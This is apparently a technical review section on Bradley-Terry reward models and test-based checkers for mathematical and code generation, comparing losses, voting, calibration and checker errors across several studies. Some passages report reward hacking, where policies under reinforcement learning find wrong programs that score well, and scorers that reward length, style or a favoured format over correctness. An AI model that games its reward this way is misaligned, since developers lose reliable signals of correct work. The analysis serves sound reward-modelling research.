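The clearest published comparison is in *AceMath*, by Liu, Chen and colleagues at Nvidia (2024). They trained reward models with 7 billion and 72 billion parameters on 356,000 problems with six solutions each. For most of the problems, they sampled four solutions from each of 14 language models. A program marked a solution right if its final answer matched the one given by OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. Some of GPT-4o mini's answers are probably wrong, so some solutions were probably mislabeled.

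Liu and colleagues dropped problems whose solutions were all right or all wrong. For each remaining problem, they chose six solutions, aiming for equal numbers of right and wrong ones. Because matching programs sometimes reject a right answer in an unfamiliar form, the researchers scored the candidates with an existing reward model and drew the six from the 14 highest-scoring right solutions and the 14 lowest-scoring wrong ones.

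The loss for a problem with k right solutions out of six is the average of −log σ(s_right − s_wrong) over all k(6 − k) pairs of a right and a wrong solution. Liu and colleagues call this loss listwise, but each term is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss for one pair. It is faster than processing each pair separately because the network reads each solution only once. With three right and three wrong solutions, which make nine pairs, the network reads six solutions instead of eighteen.

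For the test, eight language models each wrote eight solutions to every problem in seven benchmarks, which range from grade-school arithmetic to olympiad and university questions. The reward model chose one of eight solutions drawn at random from the 64 for each problem, and Liu and colleagues averaged the accuracy over 100 draws.

| Way of choosing one solution from eight | Average accuracy, % |
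|---|---|
| Best of four general-purpose reward models | 62.84 |
| Majority vote | 64.95 |
| AceMath reward model, 7B | 67.41 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B, an earlier reward model for mathematics | 68.46 |
| AceMath reward model, 72B | 69.53 |
| Perfect selection | 77.21 |

Perfect selection would solve every problem for which at least one of the eight solutions is right. The 72B model closes 37% of the gap between majority vote and this upper limit. It beat majority vote on all seven benchmarks, by 1.0 point on GSM8K and by 8.8 points on the science and mathematics questions of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. The limit is a little too high, because eight blind guesses at a four-option question include the right answer 90% of the time, and nobody reading the solutions could reliably identify the correct guess.

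A larger pool of candidates gives a reward model more chances to overrate a wrong one. In a separate test on solutions from AceMath's own 7B solver, accuracy still rose as the pool grew from 8 to 128, but only from 72.6% to 74.4%.

### The choice of loss

Liu and colleagues also retrained their reward models with cross-entropy, the loss of a pointwise classifier, and with squared error, which treats the labels as numbers to predict.

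| Model and loss | Average accuracy, % | Difference from listwise |
|---|---|---|
| 7B, listwise Bradley-Terry | 67.41 | |
| 7B, Bradley-Terry on separate pairs | 67.33 | −0.08 |
| 7B, cross-entropy | 66.93 | −0.48 |
| 7B, squared error | 66.79 | −0.62 |
| 72B, listwise Bradley-Terry | 69.53 | |
| 72B, cross-entropy | 68.66 | −0.87 |

The direction of this result matches Sun and colleagues' simulations on chat requests, where the Bradley-Terry model did better when few labels were wrong. AceMath provides the missing test on mathematics with whole language models.

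The differences are small, though. Starting the 7B reward model from a different mathematical solver lowered the score by 0.48 points, exactly as much as switching to cross-entropy, and picking the six solutions at random lowered it by 0.34. Going from 7B to 72B raised it by 2.12. Averaging over 100 draws evens out luck in which candidates are drawn, but it does not repeat the training or change the problems. On one of the benchmarks, a 500-problem sample of MATH, half a point is two or three problems. A second training run with the data in another order might well change the result by that much.

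Cross-entropy did worse at both sizes, which is some reassurance. The results therefore support using Bradley-Terry to pick a solution and give no reason to expect a classifier to do better. They are weak evidence that comparisons are more informative than single verdicts, especially since Liu and colleagues built the data for the listwise loss.

The theory does not predict a large gap either, because both losses train a model to estimate the same log-odds, up to a constant for each problem. Any difference must therefore come from training. One plausible source is that the classifier's loss penalises errors in this constant, while the Bradley-Terry loss does not. The constant has no effect on which of the eight solutions is chosen.

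### Why a vote can beat a score

All four general-purpose reward models did worse than majority vote, although half of the training data for two of them was mathematics. A majority vote compares the answers of all the solutions, whereas a reward model scores each solution from its own text. Suppose five solutions to the odd-numbers problem end in 400 and three end in 361. A well-presented solution that ends in 361 gets the same score whether it is one of three or the only one, but its chance of winning a vote depends on the other seven. No score computed from one response at a time can take the other answers into account, whether it comes from a Bradley-Terry model or a classifier.

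The value of agreement can be calculated in a simple case. Suppose 400 and 361 are the only possible answers, equally plausible in advance, and each solution is right with probability 0.6, independently of the rest. Each vote multiplies the odds of its answer by 1.5, so an answer with a three-vote lead has odds of 3.4 to 1, or a probability of 0.77. The binomial formula in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a majority of nine such solutions a 73% chance of being right. If a reward model that cannot tell the solutions apart picks one instead, the chance is 60%.

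The guide states that when solutions are right more than half the time, the vote's accuracy approaches 100% as the number of solutions grows. A lower rate is enough if the wrong answers are spread across several alternatives. For example, a right answer that appears 40% of the time will eventually win against six wrong answers that each appear 10% of the time. But if the most common answer is wrong, more samples make the vote less accurate.

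A learned score can help most on problems where correct solutions are in the minority. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) splits its test problems by whether correct solutions are in the majority. Voting was nearly perfect when they were, and the paper's verifier added nothing. On the other problems, voting did no better than a random choice. Solutions from one model also tend to share mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence that they are correct. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) instead takes the vote across independently trained models, and reports that this consensus can outperform process reward models, which score a solution step by step.

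A reward model can also do well by favouring the most common answer. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) therefore treats the majority vote as the baseline to beat. It also tests a weighted vote, which adds up the scores of the solutions that reach each answer. If all the scores were equal, this would be the same as a majority vote, so the difference between the two measures what the scores add.

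Bradley-Terry scores must be converted before they can be used as weights, because the per-prompt constant no longer cancels when scores are summed. Suppose two solutions ending in 400 score 2 and 1, and three ending in 361 score 0 each. The totals are 3 and 0, so 400 wins. Adding 5 to every score makes the totals 13 and 15, so 361 wins. Summing exp(score) instead gives totals of 10.1 and 3, and adding a constant to every score multiplies both totals by the same factor, so 400 still wins.

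### One right solution among ten

Several general-purpose reward models prefer the correct solution in over 95% of pairs on the mathematical part of RewardBench, a standard test for reward models. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning*, object that each problem has only one comparison and that the two solutions differ in style. A person wrote the correct solution and GPT-4 wrote the incorrect one, and human solutions are typically shorter and less detailed. A model that simply preferred shorter solutions would score well.

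Each problem in RewardMATH has one correct solution, rewritten by GPT-4, and nine wrong solutions from a range of models. A reward model succeeds only if it scores the correct solution above all nine. A model that scored at random would succeed 10% of the time, compared with 50% on RewardBench, so some drop in accuracy is to be expected.

Luce's choice axiom roughly predicts how far accuracy should fall when there are ten solutions to choose from instead of two. If the right solution beats each wrong one 95% of the time (odds of 19 to 1), it should rank first against nine wrong ones 68% of the time (odds of 19 to 9). The expected figure is higher if the 95% is an average over problems that vary in difficulty. The table compares this calculation with published results collected by Liu and colleagues.

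| Reward model | RewardBench pairs, % | Expected with nine wrong solutions, % | RewardMATH, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 98.7 | 89 | 20.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 96.9 | 77 | 22.2 |
| InternLM2-20B-reward | 95.1 | 68 | 34.0 |
| InternLM2-7B-reward | 94.9 | 67 | 37.3 |
| AceMath 7B | 92.6 | 58 | 57.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B | 96.0 | 73 | 68.5 |
| AceMath 72B | 97.1 | 79 | 68.9 |

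The first four models fall much further than the extra wrong solutions can explain, so their RewardBench accuracy must have come partly from style. The last three score much closer to the calculated accuracy. Size is not the main reason, because AceMath 7B does far better than InternLM2-20B. Liu and colleagues credit their training on varied solutions written by models, which also resemble the ones in RewardMATH. Math-Shepherd, a process reward model for mathematics, fell from 94.4% to 17.2%, so training on mathematics is not enough by itself. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues similarly suggest that reward models' gains on standard benchmarks may partly reflect overfitting.

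### Failing to learn correctness

The Bradley-Terry form cannot have caused any of these failures, because any scores that put the right solution above the nine wrong ones satisfy every comparison in RewardMATH. A model that picks a wrong solution has failed to learn which property to score.

*Confidence as a Reward* (Du, Li et al., 2025) reports an experiment that separates the two explanations fairly well. It started from one 7B language model and one set of that model's right and wrong solutions to MATH problems. A conventional reward model trained on this data picked the right solution on RewardMATH only 6.8% of the time. The experiment also scored each solution by the average probability that the language model itself gave to the tokens of the final answer. This score picked the right solution 27.1% of the time before any training and 36.0% after one round of DPO, which uses the same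 Bradley-Terry formula as the reward model. The large difference comes from taking the score from the answer tokens, whose probabilities draw directly on the model's ability to solve the problem.

A result of 6.8% is below chance, which requires a systematic preference for the wrong solutions. Choosing the solution whose text was most predictable to the language model scored even lower, at 2.1%. The right solutions are all GPT-4 rewrites, while the wrong ones come from many models, so style probably affects RewardMATH too, this time by putting the right solution at a disadvantage.

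If reward models fail because they cannot recognise correct mathematics, models that are better at solving problems should also be better at judging solutions. Du and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between accuracy on MATH and accuracy on RewardMATH across eight language models. AceMath's learning curves also fit this explanation. With the same kind of data and loss, reward models with 14 and 32 billion parameters improved on the harder benchmarks as training went on, while those with 0.5 and 1.5 billion hardly improved.

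*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) claims that a Bradley-Terry reward model struggles to learn whether an answer is correct and relies on substitutes such as how detailed the solution is. The paper gives this as an example in a theoretical appendix, citing other work but not testing the claim. Its main results, mostly on general preferences, compare single-number reward models with generative ones, which write a critique before choosing a response. Among models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the single-number ones did better, averaging 66% to 69% against 65% for the paper's own generative model. The paper's test on 500 MATH problems compares only generative models.

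LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* allows a partial check. The benchmark includes votes from Chatbot Arena, LMArena's website where people vote between two chatbots' answers, and solutions to MATH problems that four language models wrote and a checker graded. A baseline that uses only length matched 59.8% of people's votes on hard prompts, but only 50% of the checker's verdicts on MATH. Nine reward models matched 63% to 79% of those verdicts, so they must have used something other than length. However, length is only one aspect of detail, and the below-chance scores on RewardMATH show that some reward models do rely on surface features.

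### Scaling on objective and subjective tests

If correctness is easier than taste to capture in one number, reward models might improve more on correctness than on taste as they grow. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) report this pattern in *WorldPM*. They trained models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on about 15 million pairs of answers from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. They treated the answer with more net votes as the winner and used the Bradley-Terry loss.

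They measured the same loss on tests from other sources. Six were objective, with right answers in mathematics, code, factual knowledge and instruction following. As the training data grew, the 72B model improved on all six. The 7B model improved slightly on two and got worse on some of the harder ones, and the 1.5B model improved on none. The subjective tests used labels from Chatbot Arena voters, trained annotators and GPT-4. More training data brought no lasting improvement on any of these, and the loss sometimes rose.

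This seems to support the single-axis explanation, but subjective labels are also noisier. Even when a fifth of the test labels are randomly wrong, a good model can still reach a lower loss than a coin flip. But noise can raise a larger model's loss even if its ranking is no worse, because its wider score gaps add more to the loss when a label is wrong.

Two results suggest that noise isn't the whole explanation. Several trained annotators labelled each item, following guidelines and with a check for consensus, but their labels showed no more improvement than the others. After the researchers refitted the scale of the score gaps and adjusted for length and formatting, the 72B model did better than the 7B model on most of the subjective tests, but more training data still didn't help.

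Accuracy gives another check because it does not depend on the size of the gaps. When the 72B models were fine-tuned on about 7,000 general preference pairs, starting from WorldPM instead of an ordinary language model raised accuracy on MATH from 69.9% to 77.2%, but raised agreement with Chatbot Arena votes only from 64.8% to 66.7%. If the underlying improvement were equally large in both cases, random errors in a fifth of the Arena votes would still leave a gain of 4.3 points. Errors in about 37% of the votes would be needed to reduce the gain to the observed 1.9 points.

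The researchers favour the remaining explanation, that people weigh several qualities differently. For example, WorldPM came to rely less on length as it trained, while longer answers score higher on some of the subjective tests. The correctness of an answer to a MATH problem doesn't depend on how much a reader values brevity, so the objective tests avoid this conflict.

That is evidence that the test measures a single axis, but not that the training data does, since StackExchange voters reward clarity and completeness as well as correctness. A more direct experiment would train reward models of several sizes on right and wrong solutions, then test them on labels with errors added at the rate human annotators disagree. If larger models still scored higher, noise alone could not explain why scores on subjective tasks stay flat as models grow.

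## Evidence from code

For code, the checker is a test suite. A developer trains a scorer from it by sampling several programs for each problem, running the tests, and pairing programs that pass with programs that fail.

Zeng and colleagues had to create the tests themselves. They had GPT-4o mini rewrite questions from existing datasets and propose about 20 tests for each. A stronger model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, then wrote a program for each question, and the researchers deleted every test that this program failed. After they dropped questions with fewer than five tests left, 87,149 questions remained. The filter removes tests that contradict one another, but it can't guarantee that the remaining tests are correct, because the program may be wrong too. Filtering also produced a better scorer: the programs it chose from Llama-3.1-8B's samples were right 47.7% of the time, compared with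 45.2% without the filter.

### What a scorer adds once tests exist

Orlanski, Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Pareto Optimal Code Generation*, measured how much a Bradley-Terry scorer adds when a developer already has tests for the problem and could run them. They trained the scorer on pairs of passing and failing programs, then compared ways of choosing one of 64 programs per problem. CodeContests contains competition problems, some of which supplied training pairs. HumanEval and MBPP contain short Python exercises that the scorer had not seen.

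| Way of choosing | CodeContests, % | HumanEval, % | MBPP, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common program | 2.55 | 84.21 | 66.36 |
| Scorer (1.5B parameters) | 6.34 | 81.37 | 69.70 |
| One test, then most common program | 15.72 | 87.62 | 76.07 |
| Ten tests, then most common program | 17.12 | 92.46 | 86.06 |
| Ten tests, then scorer | 18.06 | 90.05 | 86.57 |
| All tests | 20.69 | 95.97 | 90.04 |

A single test helped far more than the scorer did. Among programs that had already passed ten tests, using the scorer instead of the vote added 0.9 points on CodeContests and 0.5 on MBPP, but subtracted 2.4 on HumanEval. The scorer often overrated programs with small bugs that left the overall structure intact, and one test can expose many of those bugs. The scorer's main advantage is speed. On CodeContests, ten tests followed by the scorer handled 66 programs a second, compared with 3 for the full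 suite.

### AceCoder's results

Zeng and colleagues' main reward model starts from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a language model specialised in code, and they also trained a version with 32 billion parameters. The table gives average accuracy over nine tests drawn from HumanEval, MBPP, BigCodeBench and LiveCodeBench. They report gains relative to greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token.

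| Model that wrote the programs | Average sample, % | Greedy, % | Best of 64, 7B scorer, % | Best of 64, 32B scorer, % | Perfect selection, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 22.4 | 24.8 | 38.6 | 41.7 | 60.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.4 | 40.9 | 49.3 | 49.8 | 72.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 51.0 | 55.2 | 57.8 | 59.2 | 78.9 |

The 7B scorer improves on greedy decoding by 13.8 points for Mistral but only 2.6 for Qwen2.5-Coder, partly because greedy decoding is a stronger baseline than a random sample. But even measured from the average sample, the scorer closes 43% of the gap to perfect selection for Mistral and only 24% for Qwen2.5-Coder, the model whose programs it trained on. On HumanEval, the programs it chose from Qwen2.5-Coder's samples did slightly worse than greedy decoding (90.9% against 91.5%).

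The paper also reports a gain of 10.7 points for the 32B scorer with Llama. That figure averages the largest gain on each test at any sample size, and on three of the nine tests only the 7B scorer reached the largest gain. With the 32B scorer and 64 samples on every test, the average gain is 8.9 points.

The results depended heavily on the scorer's base model. On Llama's programs with 16 samples, a scorer built on Qwen2.5-Coder reached 47.7%, while one built on Llama-3.1-8B reached 41.6%, barely better than greedy decoding. This fits the evidence from mathematics that models that are better at solving problems are also better at judging solutions.

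Zeng and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train each of three policies twice, once with the 7B scorer's output as the reward and once with the strict pass-or-fail verdict.

| Starting policy | Before training, % | Learned score, % | Pass or fail, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 49.6 | 51.5 | 50.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Base | 44.4 | 49.1 | 52.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | 55.2 | 55.3 | 55.9 |

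The learned score did better once, by 0.6 points, and worse twice, by 3.2 and 0.6 points. With the learned score, the base model's result on LiveCodeBench fell from 28.7% to 25.7%. Zeng and colleagues suspect reward hacking, in which the policy finds incorrect programs that score well. Another possible cause is their pairing rule, which excludes programs that fail every test. The scorer therefore never learned to mark such programs down, and a base model probably writes many of them early in training.

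### CodeScaler

In *CodeScaler*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) set out to build a scorer that could replace test execution in reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO and pass-or-fail rewards on DeepCoder, a collection of 24,000 problems whose official solutions pass all their tests. They sampled eight programs per problem and saved the programs written from step 100 to step 250. Pairing programs that passed every test, as winners, with programs that failed at least one, as losers, gave 52,574 pairs. They also added pairs in which the loser was a program for a different problem, so that irrelevant code would score badly.

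They used these pairs to further train Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a general-purpose reward model, with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. In reinforcement learning, a response with no valid program gets a reward of 0, and every other response gets ln(1 + exp(score)), which is always positive.

This conversion preserves the order of valid programs but makes training depend on the per-prompt constant. Suppose two valid programs score 2 and 0, and a third response is invalid. The rewards are 2.13, 0.69 and 0, so the second program is below the average of 0.94 and training makes it less likely. Adding 10 to both scores doesn't change any Bradley-Terry prediction, but the rewards become 12, 10 and 0. The second program is now above the average of 7.3, so training makes it more likely.

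Zhu and colleagues compared the scorer with test execution on three sets of training problems. KodCode and rStarCoder are synthetic sets with automatically generated tests. The table gives average accuracy on LiveCodeBench, CodeContests, MBPP and CodeForces, and the last column lists every benchmark on which the scorer did worse than test execution.

| Training problems | Policy | Before training, % | Test execution, % | CodeScaler, % | CodeScaler's losses, points |
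|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepCoder | 8B | 24.96 | 37.01 | 38.56 | MBPP, 0.11 |
| DeepCoder | 14B | 31.79 | 39.12 | 43.35 | none |
| KodCode | 8B | 24.96 | 33.54 | 35.26 | none |
| KodCode | 14B | 31.79 | 37.73 | 39.44 | none |
| rStarCoder | 8B | 24.96 | 35.43 | 36.07 | MBPP, 2.72 |
| rStarCoder | 14B | 31.79 | 38.42 | 40.60 | CodeContests, 0.63 |

CodeScaler won 21 of the 24 individual comparisons and had the higher average in all six rows. Most of the average gains are between 0.6 and 2.2 points, and Zhu and colleagues don't report how much the results vary across repeated training runs. The consistency of the gains is therefore more convincing than the gain in any single row.

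Two earlier reward models did worse than test execution in the same setting. With the 8B policy on DeepCoder, the untuned Skywork model reached 29.3% and Zeng and colleagues' 7B scorer reached 33.2%. Adding the validity check and the positive rewards raised the result with Skywork to 32.0%, and then replacing Skywork with CodeScaler raised it to 38.6%. Most of the improvement therefore came from training on correct and incorrect programs.

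When CodeScaler chose among eight programs written by DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B for each CodeContests problem, accuracy rose from 18.4% for a single sample to 25.1%. Zeng and colleagues' scorer reached 23.9% and Skywork 21.8%. With programs from Llama-3.1-8B, CodeScaler raised accuracy from 15.9% to 21.8%. Across the five programming languages in HumanEval-X, its gains over a single sample ranged from 1.2 points in JavaScript, where it tied with Skywork, to 8.0 points in Java.

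Zhu and colleagues also compared CodeScaler with CURE, a method that has a language model write eight tests per problem and picks the program that passes the most. CodeScaler took 0.31 seconds per problem and CURE took 3.20, not counting the time to write the programs. They call the accuracy comparable, but on LiveCodeBench CURE reached 43.6% and CodeScaler reached 41.3% in their ablation results. CodeScaler's average over the four benchmarks is 44.15% in one of their tables and 42.88% in another, so its lead over Skywork is either 3.0 or 1.7 points.

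*Scoring Verifiers* (2025) also found that tests generated by the best language models ranked programs better than reward models did on most measures. The reward models included Zeng and colleagues' 32B scorer.

### How a scorer could do better than its tests

A scorer learns from test results, so it needs some further advantage to be a better reward than the tests. Zhu and colleagues attribute this advantage to the scorer's graded output, which lets the policy learn even when all eight programs for a problem fail.

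Rewarding the fraction of tests passed gives more signal than a pass-or-fail reward because it also distinguishes between failing programs. But Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, found that it did not reliably improve on the pass-or-fail reward. Programs that passed some of the tests often pulled training in conflicting directions, and a higher fraction did not reliably indicate progress towards a fully correct program. A scorer trained on strict verdicts is at least trained to estimate the right quantity, the chance of passing every test.

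Outperforming test execution is also limited evidence that a reward recognises correct programs. In *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026), replacing the test reward with a static check, which inspects a program without running it, raised the HumanEval score of a model called DiffuCoder from 53.9% to 67.1%, even though a static check reveals little about whether an algorithm is right.

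A scorer might instead apply what it learned from well-tested problems to badly tested ones. A weak test suite that accepts a wrong program will accept it every time, as *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) points out, so rerunning the tests doesn't help. A scorer trained on similar programs that failed better tests may give the program a low score.

In one ablation, Zhu and colleagues trained a second scorer on programs labelled by KodCode's generated tests, then used each scorer to train the 8B policy on rStarCoder. The first row of the table comes from their main comparison.

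| Reward used on rStarCoder | LiveCodeBench, % | CodeContests, % | CodeForces, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| rStarCoder's own tests | 23.30 | 29.44 | 13.19 |
| Scorer trained on KodCode | 23.79 | 28.19 | 11.58 |
| Scorer trained on DeepCoder | 24.50 | 30.75 | 15.95 |

The scorer trained on KodCode labels did worse than test execution on two of the three benchmarks. It gives graded output, as CodeScaler does, so graded output alone can't explain CodeScaler's advantage on rStarCoder. Better labels probably can, although KodCode and DeepCoder differ in their problems as well as their tests. On DeepCoder, CodeScaler's labels came from the same tests as the competing reward, so something else must explain its advantage there. Possible explanations are its graded output and the general preference data behind the Skywork model.

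A scorer also allows training on problems that have no tests. Zhu and colleagues added 20,000 problems written by GPT-4o to DeepCoder's 24,000 and reached an average of 39.60% with the 8B policy. The 14.64-point gain they report is over the untrained policy. The extra problems added 1.04 points over using the same scorer on DeepCoder alone.

Another ablation relaxed the labels by counting a program as a winner if it passed more than 70% of its tests. Average accuracy after reinforcement learning fell from 38.56% to 37.94%, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to errors in the looser labels. The only losses were 4.8 points on MBPP and a small one on LiveCodeBench. Accuracy rose by 1.1 points on CodeContests and 1.8 points on CodeForces, so this result supports strict labels less strongly than the theory does.

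### Squared error and Bradley-Terry on the same task

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MARTI-MARS²*, trained two scorers from the same Skywork model that Zhu and colleagues used, also with programs for DeepCoder problems. One scorer learned from pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss. The other learned from single programs with the squared error

loss = (σ(score) − verdict)²

where the verdict is 1 for a program that passes every test and 0 otherwise. The average of this loss is lowest when σ(score) equals the pass probability, so the ideal score is the log-odds of passing. The Bradley-Terry loss has the same target up to a per-prompt constant, and in theory both scorers should rank the programs for each problem identically.

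They tested the scorers on 175 LiveCodeBench problems, using programs that several language models wrote before and after further training.

| Scorer | AUC, programs from before, % | AUC, programs from after, % |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned Skywork model | 71.2 | 73.0 |
| Bradley-Terry | 67.4 | 66.7 |
| Squared error | 78.7 | 79.3 |

This result differs widely from the theoretical prediction. However, Wang and colleagues don't say whether they calculated AUC within each problem or over all programs together. If they pooled the programs, the per-prompt constant could lower the Bradley-Terry result even if the model ranked the programs for each problem perfectly. Suppose the right and wrong programs for one problem score 2 and 0, and those for another score 5 and 3. Each right program beats the wrong one for its own problem, but the first problem's right program scores below the second problem's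 wrong one. The AUC is then 100% within each problem but 75% when the programs are pooled.

Pooling doesn't fully explain why training made the Bradley-Terry scorer worse than the untuned model it started from, since that model also learned from preference pairs and has the same free constants. Training may have shifted those constants, or the scorer may have overfitted. The pairs also leave out every problem whose programs all passed or all failed, while the squared-error scorer can learn from those problems.

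The loss is unlikely to be the obstacle. Zhu and colleagues used the same starting model, loss and source of problems, and their scorer was better than Skywork at selection. The published results for the two losses don't include the relevant comparison, which is accuracy at telling right programs from wrong ones for the same problem.

Wang and colleagues used the squared-error scorer to choose among programs that had already passed a problem's public tests. Compared with taking the last program to pass, this changed accuracy by −0.3 to +2.2 points across five settings. The average gain was 0.6 points, or about one more problem solved in every 175, similar to the small gain that Orlanski and colleagues found after ten tests.

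### Ordering, pass rates and calibration

The evidence that Bradley-Terry is adequate for code is strongest for ranking programs. Both Zeng and colleagues' scorer and CodeScaler consistently chose better programs than a random sample. CodeScaler also scored the correct program higher in 87.9% of pairs, but those pairs came from the same DeepCoder problems that supplied its training data, so the figure may be lower on new problems.

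The incorrect programs that the scorer ranked first were on average 28% longer than the correct ones it ranked first. One task was to count the swaps needed to move all the black balls to the right. A correct program of 278 characters scored 3.97, while a program of 661 characters that moved them to the left scored 7.53. Both scores fit the Bradley-Terry form equally well, so the scorer has learned a partly wrong property, as some reward models for mathematics did.

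Results after reinforcement learning are less consistent. Reward models trained with the Bradley-Terry formula did worse than test execution in two of Zeng and colleagues' three comparisons, but did better on average in all six of Zhu and colleagues', so the labels and the training set-up must matter more than the formula. How well a reward model selects programs is also a poor guide to how well it works in training. The smallest version of CodeScaler, with 1.7 billion parameters, scored lower than Skywork when choosing among eight programs (38.2% against 41.2%) but higher as a reward for the 8B policy (35.4% against 29.3%).

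Zhu and colleagues extended training from 250 to 650 steps and found no reward hacking. The score and the pass rate were both still rising. But the Qwen Team (2026) argues in *The Verification Horizon*, based on its work on coding agents, that no fixed reward stays effective as a policy improves.

None of the three studies of Bradley-Terry code scorers measured calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies. Zhu and colleagues call their rewards "well-calibrated", but their evidence is accuracy and the gap between average scores (10.94 for correct programs and 3.77 for incorrect ones). Their scorer appears overconfident. The reported effect size implies that the scores have a standard deviation of about 4.2. If the scores are roughly normal, the Bradley-Terry formula gives the higher-scoring program an average winning probability of about 95%, but that program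 was correct in only 88% of pairs. This rough estimate assumes that differences between problems contribute little to the spread of scores.

Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, measured calibration, but for a pointwise classifier, which uses the record of a coding agent's work to estimate the probability that the agent solved the task. They compared two early versions that improved selection by similar amounts, 4.7 and 4.5 points. When used as rewards, one produced steady improvement and the other made training collapse. The version that failed had an AUC 0.095 lower and a calibration error three times as large, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

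In a further experiment, Shum and colleagues kept the amount of training data fixed and changed the ratio of successful to failed attempts from 2:1 to 1:8. Calibration worsened much more than ordering did. The average gap between predicted and actual success rates rose from 0.08 to 0.35, while AUC fell only from 0.805 to 0.778 and accuracy at choosing one of 32 attempts fell from 62.0% to 60.2%.

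## When the check differs from the goal

A scorer trained on a checker's verdicts learns what the checker accepts, which isn't always what the developer wants. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of checker error. With random errors, every right response has the same chance of being misjudged, and so does every wrong response, though the two chances may differ. Systematic errors depend on something in the prompt or the response, such as the answer's format. Random errors make the scores less precise, but systematic errors can be worse, because the Bradley-Terry model may fit them perfectly and still give the highest score to a wrong response.

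### Random errors

Suppose a labeller records the wrong winner with probability e, whatever the pair. If A should win with probability p, the labels show A winning with probability

(1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = (1 − 2e)p + e

As long as e is below one half, the recorded probability rises with p and is above one half whenever p is, so the better response still wins more often than it loses. But the recorded probability always lies between e and 1 − e, so its log-odds can't exceed log((1 − e)/e). When e is 0.1, the cap is 2.20, even for a response that should win every time.

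The cap compresses large gaps more than small ones, which breaks the cycle condition. A checker that grades single responses makes its mistakes before the responses are paired, and the same error rate at that stage does not break the condition. The table compares the two cases for responses with pass probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2.

| Pair | No errors | 10% of pair labels wrong | 10% of single verdicts wrong |
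|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.8 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| B and C | 0.8 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| A and C | 0.941 | 0.853 | 0.890 |

From two probabilities of 0.74, the Bradley-Terry model predicts 0.890 for A against C. Wrong pair labels give 0.853 instead, while wrong verdicts give exactly 0.890. This is because wrong verdicts only change the three pass probabilities to 0.74, 0.5 and 0.26, and the discordant-pair formula still applies.

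Checkers rarely make both mistakes equally often. Let f be the share of wrong responses that a checker accepts and m the share of right responses that it rejects. A response with a true pass probability of a then passes with probability

f + (1 − f − m)a

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of checker error, gives the same expression for the average reward. The order of the responses stays the same if f and m add up to less than 1, but the two errors make responses harder to tell apart at different parts of the scale. The next table gives the odds that the better of two responses wins a discordant pair.

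| True pass probabilities | No errors | 14% of right responses rejected | 14% of wrong responses accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 and 0.9 | 11 | 1.7 | 10.8 |
| 0.1 and 0.01 | 11 | 10.8 | 1.7 |

Wrong rejections make good and excellent responses hard to tell apart, and wrong acceptances do the same for poor and hopeless ones.

In reinforcement learning with GRPO, subtracting the group mean removes f and leaves the signal scaled by 1 − f − m, so random errors should mostly slow training down. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on a 500-problem sample of MATH with the rewards reversed for 40% of the training questions, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were wrong, which the simple theory does not predict.

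All of this assumes one error rate for all pairs. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) studies raters who notice some differences more easily than others, and gives an example where the fitted scores rank the responses wrongly. A is better than B, and B is better than C. Raters pick the better response 60% of the time for A and B, 60% for A and C, and 88% for B and C, so the majority is correct for every pair. But with equally many comparisons of each pair, the best-fitting scores are about 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C, which puts B first because it beats C so often.

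### A perfect fit to the wrong target

In Xing's example the misfit can be detected because the three log-odds violate the cycle condition, but a systematic error may be undetectable. For example, suppose the same three responses have pass probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, and only C uses a format that the checker favours, which makes its odds of passing 64 times what they should be.

| Response | Chance of being correct | Score for correctness | Bonus for format | Fitted score |
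|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 1.386 | 0 | 1.386 |
| B | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.2 | −1.386 | 4.159 | 2.773 |

C now beats A with probability 0.8, A beats B with probability 0.8, and C beats B with probability 0.941. An error-free checker produced the same three probabilities, but with the responses in a different order. The cycle condition holds exactly, yet C has the highest score despite being the least likely to be correct.

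Anything that raises an answer's probability of passing also raises its score, whether it is sound algebra or a box around the answer, because the pass-or-fail derivation does not assume that passing answers are correct.

Xing proves the corresponding result for human raters. Suppose a rater's log-odds for a pair are a constant times the difference in true value, plus the difference in some default attraction, such as a familiar format. Then Bradley-Terry scores represent the choices exactly, and each score is the constant times the item's true value, plus its default attraction. Xing also proves that comparisons alone can't separate the two, because any set of true values fits the same data with some set of defaults. More comparisons or a larger network therefore wouldn't help. The paper is about inattentive people rather than programs, but this algebra is the same for both.

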